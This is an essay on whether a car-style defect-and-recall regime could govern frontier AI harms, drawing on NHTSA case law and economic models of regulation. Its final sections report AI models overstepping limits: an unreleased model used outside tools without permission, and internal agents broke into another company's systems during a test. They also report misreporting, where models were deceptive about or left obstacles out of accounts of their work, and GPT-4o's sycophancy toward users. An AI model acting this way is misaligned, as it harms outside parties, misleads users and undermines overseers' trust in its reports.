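# Could a Defect-and-Recall Regime Govern Harms from Frontier AI?

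## How defect-and-recall regulation works, and the dispute over using it for frontier AI

Under a defect-and-recall regime, a company may sell a product without asking permission, but a public authority can order the company to fix, limit or withdraw it if it turns out to have a dangerous flaw. The United States has regulated car safety this way since Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act (the Safety Act) in 1966. The question is whether the same design could govern harms from the most capable AI models.

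Lawyers call this kind of action, taken only after a defect or harm has come to light, ex post regulation. Under ex ante regulation, a maker has to satisfy tests, audits or other rules before release. The strictest form is licensing, where a product stays off the market until an authority approves it. American vehicle law is not purely ex post, as the steps below show.

### From certificate to recall order

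The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issues federal safety standards, and the maker must certify that its vehicle meets them, as NHTSA (2020) restated in a notice about vehicles of novel design. NHTSA does not certify vehicles itself, and the maker can begin selling once it has certified the vehicle. SEMA, a trade association for companies that make aftermarket car parts, advises that engineering analyses, tests and computer simulations can all supply a reasonable basis for the certificate, so the maker does not have to crash a car first.

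New technology often arrives before there are standards to cover its hazards. In Enforcement Guidance Bulletin 2016-02, NHTSA (2016) acknowledges that it has traditionally set standards only once a technology is "developed and proven". Until then, it relies on its authority over defects, which applies whether or not a standard exists. The AI debate is about this part of vehicle law, and a government that copied it alone would start without the minimum requirements that standards set for cars.

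Under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, a manufacturer that learns of a defect in vehicles already on the road and decides "in good faith" that it relates to safety must notify the Secretary of Transportation, whose powers NHTSA exercises, as well as owners, purchasers and dealers. This duty depends on the company's own judgement, an obvious weakness, so NHTSA also looks for defects itself. It reads drivers' complaints and weighs how often a problem occurs against how serious the consequences could be, according to its *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*. NHTSA does not need a fixed number of reports before it investigates.

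Under NHTSA's process, investigators send the manufacturer an information request and allow six weeks for an answer. They can then close the case, seek a recall or move to an engineering analysis, which allows twelve months for testing components, inspecting vehicles and conducting surveys. A panel of agency experts reviews the result. The remaining steps are a letter requesting a recall, an initial decision that a defect exists, a public meeting, a final decision and the recall order. The U.S. Code requires the government to publish its initial decision, share the information behind it, and hear from the manufacturer and anyone else with an interest before making a final decision. The order then requires the manufacturer to notify owners and remedy the defect free of charge.

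If a maker still refuses, the government has to go to court. The leading case is *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), which lawyers call *Wheels*, decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The court said that the trial starts afresh and the government bears the burden of proof. This can be slow. In September 1968 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader wrote to NHTSA's predecessor about an accident caused by a broken truck wheel. In November 1970 the agency directed General Motors (GM) to notify owners of the trucks, which were from the 1960 to 1965 model years. In 1975 the appeals court sent the case back for trial on a factual dispute.

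### The two legal questions

To order a recall, the agency must find that a product contains a defect and that the defect poses an unreasonable risk to safety. NHTSA set out this test in the 2016 bulletin, where it explained how its powers apply to self-driving cars and other automated safety technology.

The statute defines "defect" circularly, as including "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material", so the D.C. Circuit set out a test in *Wheels*. A vehicle or part is defective if it suffers a significant number of failures in normal operation, including failures caused by foreseeable owner carelessness but excluding those caused by ordinary wear. "Significant" means more than trivial. Courts apply no fixed percentage and instead consider circumstances such as the failure rates of comparable parts and how important the part is to safety.

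The number of failures can be small relative to the number of units sold. GM had fitted about 810,000 of the wheels. The government produced sworn statements from 160 owners reporting 436 failures, or roughly one wheel in 1,860, and the court accepted that as significant. The government did not have to explain why the wheels broke, because a part's performance record can establish a defect without an engineering diagnosis. The remaining question for trial was whether owners had overloaded their trucks so grossly that no maker could have foreseen it.

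NHTSA assesses risk by asking what the defect will do from now on, and it generally looks for a "non-negligible" number of crashes, injuries or deaths. Courts have not required a large number. In *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (D.C. Cir. 1977), known as *Pitman Arms*, a steering part in 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs could snap and leave the driver unable to steer. GM had sold six times as many replacements for those cars as for neighbouring model years. GM's expert predicted just two injuries, one of them incapacitating, over the remaining life of about 40,000 cars, and put the chance of a death below 1%. The court held that the government should have won without a trial, because the part failed while people were driving and the driver lost control when it did, which was enough to make the risk unreasonable.

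### A defect without any failures

In the bulletin, NHTSA claims that the regime can apply before any part has failed. According to the agency, a part's performance record matters when nobody knows why it fails. Once engineers know the root cause of a hazard in software or another electronic system, "a defect exists regardless of whether there have been any actual performance failures". If the hazard is grave enough, an "exceedingly small" number of expected injuries can make the risk unreasonable, even if the defect has not yet hurt anyone.

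The phrase "exceedingly small" comes from the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), or *Carburetors*. Workers had badly fitted a metal plug in the carburetors of some 1965 and 1966 cars, and if the plug came loose, petrol could spill onto the engine and catch fire. GM argued that most of the fires had already happened, and one of its forecasts put future injuries at between fewer than one and three. The judges replied that even such a number was "unreasonably large" for a defect this dangerous. They also noted the harm caused by delay. NHTSA had decided some years earlier not to order a notice, largely because GM predicted that failures would drop off, but the prediction proved wrong and the order came only in 1974.

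The bulletin also gives examples of designs that NHTSA might treat as unreasonably risky. One is an electronic gearshift that gives drivers so little feedback that they may get out mistakenly believing the car is in park. Another is a semi-autonomous driving system that does not adequately account for distracted drivers. NHTSA later investigated Tesla's Autopilot over this issue.

The bulletin is guidance, and NHTSA states in it that it lacks the force of law and that the agency may revise it without notice. The case law also supports the agency's positions less than the bulletin's phrasing suggests. In *Carburetors*, the tiny number of expected injuries mattered only to the question of risk; GM had conceded the defect after at least 665 reported engine fires. It had also conceded the defect in *Pitman Arms*. NHTSA cites *Wheels* for its root-cause rule, but the court decided something closer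 to the converse, that failures can prove a defect when the cause is unknown.

The clearest judicial support comes from Judge Leventhal, who had written *Wheels*. In a partial dissent in *Pitman Arms*, he argued that tests showing a part is likely to fail under ordinary conditions can identify a defect. Early in a car's life, he added, such proof should let the government enforce a notice "without waiting to see how many people would be hurt or killed". The D.C. Circuit majority agreed with much of his opinion but did not specify which parts. NHTSA's reading seems reasonable, since a badly built part is defective in any ordinary sense before it breaks, but none of these three cases tested it.

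The regime has two versions, and people arguing about recall for AI can misunderstand each other if they have different ones in mind. In the failure-record version, the authority waits for failures to accumulate and infers the defect from them. In the known-hazard version, it acts once somebody has identified the cause of a serious danger, even if nothing has failed yet. If a tester finds a repeatable way around a model's safeguards (the trained refusals and filters that stop it from giving dangerous help), an authority with known-hazard powers could treat that as a defect the same day, while one confined to the failure record would have to wait until enough people had used the method.

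Regulators can build a record of failures only if those failures leave evidence. In *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988), the government had only circumstantial evidence of failure, and the D.C. Circuit judges called the case "starkly different" from earlier ones, which involved broken wheels and snapped steering arms. When an AI model gives a criminal useful advice, there is no broken part for regulators to examine.

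The known-hazard version requires some agreement about what will happen. In *Carburetors*, nobody disputed that at least a few more engines would catch fire; the parties disagreed about how many, and whether so few mattered. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of enabling a catastrophe is different because the expected harm may be enormous even though the most likely number of catastrophes is zero. NHTSA gives low frequency less weight when the hazard is substantial, but its examples are fire and stalling. The AI equivalent would have to specify how improbable a harm can be and still justify an order.

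### Applying the model to frontier AI

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, such as those that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build. Most people use these models as hosted models, which run on servers the developer controls, so the developer can change a model or switch it off for everyone at once. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can keep and run a copy.

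For an AI model, "recall" therefore has to cover any correction after release, from a patch or a return to an earlier version to full withdrawal. Correcting a hosted model should be easier than recalling cars, which depends on owners bringing them in. According to a Senate report that the D.C. Circuit cited in *Wheels*, 75% of owners responded when the maker paid for the repair, but only 7.6% did in one case where GM would not pay. For an open-weight model, even 7.6% may be optimistic among the users who matter most, since a person who keeps a copy for its dangerous uses has no reason to give it up.

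A recall regime also differs from lawsuits, the other familiar ex post remedy. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) examines how far tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, could discipline AI developers. Several of the limits it describes also apply to recall, though not all equally. A regulator does not need an injured plaintiff, and it can pool complaints that no single victim would take to court. It can also order a correction even when the damage exceeds what the company could pay.

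The case against relying on such a regime rests on the kinds of harm frontier AI could cause. Some would be rare, and a catastrophe that happens once produces no failure record until it is too late to use one. Others would be hard to attribute. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a criminal uses an AI system to steal a woman's bank login, she may never discover that AI was involved, let alone whose. Election interference and damage to public information spread thinly over millions of people, who have no concrete injury to report. Some harms are also irreversible. A recall can prevent more engine fires but can't help the people already hurt, and if thousands had already died, preventing a repeat would not be enough. Known-hazard powers would partly address this, since an authority could act before the first disaster, but they would not help much if the hazard came to light after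 a developer had published the weights. On this view, some requirements have to apply before release. Van der Merwe and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about liability, which they regard as a complement to ex ante rules but an inadequate substitute for them.

Those who think licensing is premature argue that officials can't write a test to separate safe models from unsafe ones until they know which flaws do harm in practice. The D.C. Circuit read the Safety Act as showing that Congress cared about how cars perform in public use, and much less about how they perform on the manufacturer's proving ground. The case for learning from use seems stronger for a general-purpose model, which has no load rating or single intended use, and whose users will try things that no tester thought of. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one, but they accept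 that rules can fall behind a fast-moving technology and that regulators will probably know less than the companies they oversee. A court ruling after the event can at least look at what actually happened. Opponents of licensing say it would write today's guesses into law and keep useful products off the market because of them. They would rather learn about defects from use and set any pre-release standards as NHTSA traditionally has, once there is experience to base them on.

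## Choosing which harms can be left to correction after release

A government that adopts a recall regime still has to decide which harms it can safely leave until after release. Economists have worked on this question since the 1980s, at first by comparing lawsuits with safety rules and more recently by modelling how a regulator finds out whether a new product is dangerous. Their advice ranges from releasing at once to waiting for decades. They disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about whether society can undo a release and whether anyone can learn about the danger without releasing the product.

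### Shavell's four conditions

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared making people pay for the accidents they cause with telling them in advance what precautions to take. He argued that the better way to get people to take care depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm or might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

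If a company understands its product better than officials do, making it pay for accidents can lead it to take precautions that officials might not think to require. Frontier developers usually know more about their own models than officials do, which favours acting after release, but this advantage shrinks for risks that nobody understands yet. The case for setting rules in advance is stronger for harms that would exceed a company's assets or that no victim could trace to it, because the company has little financial reason to prevent them.

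Waiting for harm before acting is usually cheaper to administer than regulating in advance. Shavell (2012) compared regulation with negligence, the rule that makes careless injurers pay, and showed in a simple model that negligence is cheaper to enforce because courts examine conduct only after harm has occurred. The saving is large when regulators would otherwise have to inspect millions of drivers. It should be much smaller for frontier AI, because a handful of companies release a few major models a year and a government could afford to inspect them all.

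Recall combines features of Shavell's two options. Like a court, a recall authority steps in only when something has gone wrong or looks likely to, so it keeps much of the saving without depending on a plaintiff or on the developer's ability to pay. But it still has to recognise the defect, and the developer often holds most of the evidence.

Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), found that neither liability nor regulation gets the level of care right by itself. Regulators lack information, and injurers may avoid a lawsuit or be unable to pay, so using both is generally better. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) argues that safety standards set beforehand by a regulator can also lead to more useful activity. Courts make mistakes, and unpredictable lawsuits discourage companies from entering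 a market or trying something new.

These arguments are mostly about incentives. They don't settle what a regulator should do while everyone, including the developer, is still finding out whether the product is safe.

### Testing first, or releasing and withdrawing

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a product that is either good or bad for society, but nobody knows which at first. The company can pay for tests before release. Once the product is on sale, evidence keeps arriving at no direct cost, though it may arrive faster or slower than before. An ideal planner would abandon the product if tests pushed confidence in it too low, release it once confidence was high enough, and withdraw it if later evidence turned bad. An unregulated company would release immediately, without testing, and never withdraw, because in the model it earns the same profit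 from a good product as from a bad one.

The regulator has three tools. It can impose liability, which makes the company pay for as long as a bad product stays on the market. It can order withdrawal once confidence falls to a set level, which is the tool closest to recall. Or it can add an approval stage, which lets it control release as well as withdrawal.

The right mix of liability, approval and withdrawal depends on how much a product benefits people other than its maker. If the maker captures all the benefit of a good product, making it pay for all the harm of a bad one produces the ideal result. But if society gains a lot that the maker can't charge for, liability discourages the maker from even testing promising products. Henry and colleagues would then drop liability and rely on approval and withdrawal, with lenient standards for both. They cite medicines as an industry with large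 benefits of this kind and aircraft as an intermediate case.

If frontier AI also benefits many people who never pay the developer, this result is awkward for both sides of the licensing dispute, because it supports an approval stage over lawsuits but also supports making approval fairly easy to get.

In the model, a recall power can also affect what happens before release. Suppose liability and a withdrawal order would take a bad product off the market at the same point. Under liability, the company withdraws the product once it is no longer profitable, whereas a withdrawal order arrives while the product is still making money, so the company wants to delay the order. If testing is cheap enough, the company will test for longer and enter the market with stronger evidence.

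This works because Henry and colleagues assume that evidence of harm arrives in a noisy but continuous stream, and that a bad product does harm at a steady rate until someone withdraws it. These assumptions might fit a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice in a small share of conversations reasonably well, but they would not fit a model that does nothing alarming for a year and then helps someone cause a disaster.

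*Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) assumes that only use can reveal a product's effects, which strengthens the case for release. In its model, a regulator can block an activity or allow it. If the regulator allows the activity, it learns after one period how much good or harm the activity does, and can then order the company to undo it. Undoing the activity has a cost, which the regulator counts as a loss to society.

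The regulator should block the activity beforehand only if it expects harm on average and undoing the activity would cost more than a certain threshold. Below that threshold, it should allow even an activity it expects to be harmful, because the activity may turn out well and the regulator can stop it if it doesn't. But if the expected harm is bad enough, the regulator should block the activity no matter how little it would cost to undo.

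When reversal is expensive, the regulator also lets some harmful activities continue. Suppose undoing an activity costs 10 units and the remaining period counts five times as much as the first. The regulator will undo the activity only if it does more than 2 units of harm per period. It will tolerate an activity that does 1 unit, even though it would have blocked that activity had it known about the harm beforehand.

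Ottaviani and Wickelgren also find that greater uncertainty strengthens the case for allowing an activity, provided the average outcome stays the same. The result does not apply when the added uncertainty comes from a remote chance of catastrophe with no equally large upside, because that chance also makes the average outcome worse. It is therefore not an argument against precaution in such cases.

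Companies can deliberately make reversal harder. Ottaviani and Wickelgren give the example of Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, which American and European authorities approved in 2014. Facebook later began integrating the two services, which made a break-up harder, and by 2020 the Federal Trade Commission was suing the company. An AI developer could similarly build its model into the daily work of banks and hospitals, so that switching it off would itself cause serious harm. The threat of reversal can also deter companies from launching useful products, so a regulator may sometimes do better to promise a lenient review, or none.

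### Learning by waiting and learning by use

The most cautious of these models comes from Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. They imagine an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses (a "disaster"). If it does, some sectors that have switched can't switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become.

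While nothing bad happens, society becomes more confident. If μ is the current estimate of the chance that a disaster will ever come, and λ the rate at which it would arrive if it were coming, then μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). A sector should adopt the technology once

extra output now > μ × λ × η × (loss if a disaster strikes and the sector is stuck),

where η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. As time passes, μ falls and the new technology pulls further ahead of the old one, so more sectors pass the test. Adoption should be gradual, typically starting slowly and speeding up later.

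Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a disaster that has a 20% chance of occurring and would arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology would then be unable to switch back to the old one, and annual damages would be one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one grows at 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60. Faster growth justifies slower adoption because the potential damage grows along with the benefits, and because a short delay sacrifices little when most of the gains lie far in the future. When damages are small compared with a sector's output, faster growth favours faster adoption.

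Those decades are not a forecast, because the damage figures are assumptions and Acemoglu and Lensman themselves urge caution about their conclusions. The model's case for delay depends on some sectors being unable to switch back instantly. If they all could, η would be zero, the right-hand side of the inequality would vanish, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive. The model also assumes that society learns at the same rate however much it adopts the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman chose this assumption for simplicity and argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they accept that early use might teach society more.

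Gans (2024) disagrees on this point in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He replaces their assumption, which he calls "lab learning", with learning by doing. In his two-period model, the probability that a harmful technology is discovered to be harmful in the first period equals its rate of adoption. The regulator therefore learns nothing if no one adopts the technology, and finds out for certain whether it is harmful if adoption is full. Delaying adoption then means losing knowledge as well as benefits.

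Let b be the benefit per unit of adoption, d the damage if the technology is harmful (with d larger than b), μ the chance that it is harmful, and δ the weight on the second period. Without any learning, the regulator should adopt only if μ is below b/d. If it can learn from use and reverse the decision, the benefit from full adoption is b − μd now plus δ(1 − μ)b later, because it continues only if the technology proves safe. That total is positive whenever μ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb). (Gans's January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, which does not follow from the payoffs in his own proof.)

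With illustrative values of b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, a regulator that can't learn should adopt the technology only if the chance of harm is below 25%. One that can learn from use and reverse the decision should accept a chance of up to about 39%. Above 25%, it accepts an expected loss in the first period to find out whether the technology is worth keeping.

If adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning by doing can either lower or raise the best level of early adoption. On the same numbers, a regulator that puts the chance of harm at 20% would adopt fully if it could learn nothing. If it could learn from use, it should stop at about 69% adoption in the first period to avoid locking in a mistake everywhere. A regulator that puts the chance at 27% would adopt nothing if it couldn't learn, but should adopt about 45% if it could, because partial use might show that the technology is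 safe. If the regulator can instead learn in the lab, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, early use has no value as an experiment. Learning then doesn't affect early adoption when release is reversible, and can only slow it when release is irreversible.

So Gans can be right about some harms, and Acemoglu and Lensman about others. Gans thinks testing in advance works when the lab resembles the world closely enough, as it does for medicines and building codes, but works less well when the harm depends on how people respond. In his example, a trial of generative AI in education might show that it makes students harder to assess and less motivated, but miss new ways of learning that take longer to emerge. Conversely, a new social media algorithm could look harmless at first but change behaviour after wide use.

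Frontier AI poses some harms that developers can test for before release and others that are hard to foresee until people use it. Testers can ask a model to break into a copy of a computer network without giving the public access to the model, and learn something about what it could do to a real network. They will find it much harder to predict how millions of students or fraudsters will use it. Labs can often examine, at least partly, the risks that most worry supporters of licensing, and nobody would want to learn about those risks from public use.

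A regulator can also allow a limited release. In a commentary, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that harms show up while people can still limit the damage. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a similar approach in which the regulator decides whether a system can go straight to the public or needs a restricted trial first, then uses the results of any trial to release or withdraw it. They prefer this to a tax on expected harm, which fails in their model because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each of them believes.

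A real regulator learns both by waiting and from the technology's use, as Koh and Sanguanmoo assume in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026). In their model, a company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale it back. The company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks than society is, perhaps because other people bear some of the harm or because it keeps a disproportionate share of the gains. The regulator doesn't know exactly how the company learns or exactly what it wants.

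Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is an adaptive speed limit. In each period the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology itself, given what it currently knows, and forbids the company to go further. Below that limit, the company pays nothing and can go as slowly as it likes. They prove that no other policy guarantees society a better worst-case outcome across all the ways the company might learn and all the preferences they allow it to have. The intuition is that when a risk-loving company holds back voluntarily, it must see some advantage in keeping its options open, and a society with more to lose benefits from that restraint too. They also show that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon partway through.

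Koh and Sanguanmoo's model does not allow for recall, because it assumes that scale never decreases. That assumption seems right for published model weights but too pessimistic for a hosted AI system, where an authority that could reliably order a shutdown should be able to allow a higher limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the limit for AI should be, or who should set and enforce it. They do suggest that another reason to go slowly is to give researchers and institutions time to find ways to reduce the harm.

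They also write that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm by June 2026, when they were writing, and scaling had taught people a great deal. This is a fair point about harms that show up quickly, but it is weaker evidence about rare disasters. With Acemoglu and Lensman's illustrative numbers, three years without a disaster would lower the estimated chance of one only from 20% to about 18%.

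### A worked example

A simple calculation puts reversibility and testing on the same scale. Suppose a developer has a finished model, and a government can either let it release the model now and rely on recall, or make it test for some months first. Let

- B be the benefit to society of each month on the market
- D the number of months that testing takes
- q the chance that the model has a serious defect
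- s the share of such defects that the test would catch
- H the monthly harm from a defect after release
- T the number of months until a recall takes effect
- I the harm that nobody can undo, even after a recall.

Testing costs society B × D in lost benefits. It prevents harm only if the model has a defect and the test catches it, which happens with probability q × s. If the test misses the defect, the harm happens anyway, just later. Releasing now is therefore better when

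B × D > q × s × (H × T + I).

A hypothetical model brings in $200 million of benefits a month, so delaying its release for a three-month test costs $600 million. The model has a 5% chance of a serious defect, and the test would catch half of such defects, so testing has a 2.5% chance of preventing harm. For the test to be worthwhile, each defect it catches would have to do $600 million ÷ 0.025 = $24 billion of harm. A defect that costs $100 million a month and takes six months to recall does $600 million of that harm before the recall is complete. The test therefore breaks even when the remaining harm, I, is $23.4 billion.

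If the recall undoes everything else, so that I is zero, the test prevents only $15 million of harm on average and costs $600 million. The government should therefore leave that defect to recall, even if the defect cost $1 billion a month. Deaths could justify the test. A government that valued each life at $10 million would reach the threshold at 2,340 deaths.

I is an average over all the defects the test might catch, so it can be large even if most of them leave no lasting damage. If one defect in a thousand caused a $23.4 trillion catastrophe and the others caused no permanent harm, the average would be $23.4 billion. The test would then have been worth its cost even if the model's developer released many versions without incident.

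The threshold also depends heavily on some of the other numbers:

| Change to the example | Irreversible harm at which testing first becomes better |
|---|---|
| None | $23.4 billion |
| Testing takes 1 month | $7.4 billion |
| Testing takes 12 months | $95.4 billion |
| The chance of a defect is 20% | $5.4 billion |
| The test catches 90% of defects | $12.7 billion |
| The test catches 5% of defects | $239.4 billion |
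| Recall takes 24 months | $21.6 billion |

People who oppose licensing because officials don't yet know what to test for are in effect claiming that s is low, and their argument is strong if s is as low as 5%. But s differs between kinds of defect. A government could reasonably require a one-month test for a dangerous capability that testers know how to measure, and leave the effects on students' motivation to be discovered after release.

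In this example, quadrupling the time to recall hardly matters, because the monthly harm is small compared with the threshold. But if a model's weights are open and people keep using their copies, a defect that does $100 million of harm a month does $24 billion of harm over 20 years, even without an irreversible event.

The formula omits the benefits lost when a recall takes a product off the market. Suppose the developer needs six months to repair a recalled model, but could have repaired the defect during the original test. Releasing first then risks losing another $1.2 billion of benefits, and the threshold drops to $22.2 billion. If nobody can repair the defect, the model ends up off the market either way, and releasing first at least provides some benefits before the recall.

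It also ignores what people learn from use, which is Gans's main reason for releasing early. Months of use may reveal defects that no test covers, and may also show that a suspected danger isn't real. It also leaves out risk aversion. Acemoglu and Lensman leave this out of their own model too, but acknowledge that it can make a first-order difference to how a society should trade growth against disaster. A government that would rather give up some expected benefit than gamble on a catastrophe should require testing well before I reaches $23.4 billion.

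Finally, the calculation compares only two choices and leaves out a limited release. Releasing the model to 1% of users during the three months of testing would bring some of the benefits and lessons of a full release. If the harm comes from ordinary use, as with bad medical advice, this would reduce it in proportion. If a single user could do most of the damage, the reduction might be small, and the choice of users would matter a great deal.

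## Defining a defect: from tests before release or from experience of use

Testing before release is worthwhile only if it catches a good share of serious defects, and testers can only catch what they know to look for. People who think licensing is premature doubt that anyone knows what to look for in frontier AI. A truck wheel is defective if it breaks under a load it should carry, but a general-purpose model has no such specification, and its developer often learns what it is for by watching how people use it.

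Drug regulators require tests before release, and Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain in *An FDA for AI?* why this works. Although a new drug could in theory cause endless kinds of harm, regulators know where to look for most of the risk. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, so researchers have studied liver damage closely and have standard ways to measure it and estimate its probability. Side effects are also likely to appear in trials often enough for statistical analysis. Frontier AI fits this pattern poorly, they argue, partly because of Knightian uncertainty, which means that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the harms. They treat this as one of several obstacles to approval regulation, and they think that better tests and experience with other AI rules could help overcome some of them.

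The argument from experience is therefore that a model has no standard to fall short of and that nobody can foresee the failures that matter. OpenAI's record with ChatGPT in 2025 is useful evidence on both claims.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, which pushed the model towards answers people liked, and people often like agreement. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which AI researchers call sycophancy.

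OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good before release, and the small number of users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it chose to launch because of the positive signals from users.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Users soon reported that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes reports that it supported delusions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, at a time when ChatGPT had 500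 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

This is close to the best case for correction after release. Tests missed the flaw, the public found it within days, and the developer could withdraw the product from everyone at once. But it is weaker evidence that only use can define a defect, because OpenAI already had a standard. Its Model Spec, a published document describing how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Staff had also discussed the risk for some time, but OpenAI had no test for it.

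The trial with real users also gave a misleading result. Sycophancy pleases the people it misleads, so users rated the sycophantic answers well. A regulator that relied on customer satisfaction would have made the same mistake as OpenAI. Experience of use became informative only when people examined what the model was telling users.

A regulator could treat a serious departure from the developer's own written specification as evidence of a defect. This would answer the objection that general-purpose models have no specification, but it would give developers a reason to promise as little as possible. The regulator would probably have to say which subjects a specification must cover.

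### What OpenAI learned about users in distress

The claim about foresight has better support. In its account of the sycophancy episode, OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many users showed signs of serious distress. The percentages below come from that report. The numbers of people assume 800 million weekly users, a figure that Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* attributes to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

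| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These estimates are uncertain because the signs are rare. A detector that wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000 would by itself produce a figure of 0.05%, most of the estimate for psychosis and mania. OpenAI warned that its numbers might change materially as its methods improved. Some people are also counted in more than one row.

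More importantly, the table shows how many users were in distress, but not how many ChatGPT harmed. Some of them would have been just as ill without it, and some may have got useful help. A failure record would have to count bad answers. OpenAI estimated that its latest update had cut the rate of answers that fell short of its guidelines by 65% to 80%, depending on the subject. A regulator would also need the rate itself for ordinary traffic, which OpenAI did not publish.

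OpenAI's tests give a rough idea of what it had missed earlier. For each of three subjects, it assembled more than 1,000 difficult conversations and scored how often a model's answers met its guidelines. The previous version of GPT-5 scored 77% on suicide and self-harm, which OpenAI's standard safety tests already covered, but only 50% on emotional reliance and 27% on other mental-health emergencies, which they did not. The comparison is only suggestive, because the three sets of conversations may differ in difficulty and because, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Still, one would expect this pattern if developers mostly fix the problems they measure.

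The updated model scored between 91% and 97% on all three, and OpenAI added the two new subjects to the standard tests for future releases. OpenAI needed experience of use to discover the problem, but neither it nor its competitors need to discover it again with every model. A regulator could require every developer of a popular chatbot to run similar tests before release, much as NHTSA has traditionally written vehicle standards after a technology has been in use for a while.

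Even with all this experience, OpenAI still had to define what counted as a bad answer, and it asked outside clinicians to review its definitions. More than 170 clinicians helped with the work as a whole. When clinicians rated the same answers, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. An authority that waits for evidence from use should expect similar disagreements about what the evidence means.

### A model that failed its tests

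In September 2026, OpenAI dropped plans to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra because of what it found in internal tests. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. She said it was more deceptive, in that it did not always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. It was also more likely to proceed with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

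OpenAI recognised these flaws without members of the public having to suffer from them first. It also didn't need a complete specification, because it could compare the model with the one before it. Courts similarly look at comparable parts to judge whether a car part fails too often. This method would miss a flaw shared by every model in the series.

A comparison also doesn't establish how much deterioration is too much. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and making it persistent enough to finish difficult work. OpenAI alone decided what balance was acceptable, and it made that decision again less than two months later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra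 and Sol*, the new model was similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That may well be a smaller problem than the one that stopped GPT-6.1, but an authority would need a published threshold to tell.

Some of OpenAI's tests came from experience, though not from a public release. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of its internal agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) were working on a cybersecurity test when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its public version, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Developers can evidently learn about defects by using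 their own models, although in this case that use still harmed an outside company.

### Predicting failures too rare to see in a test

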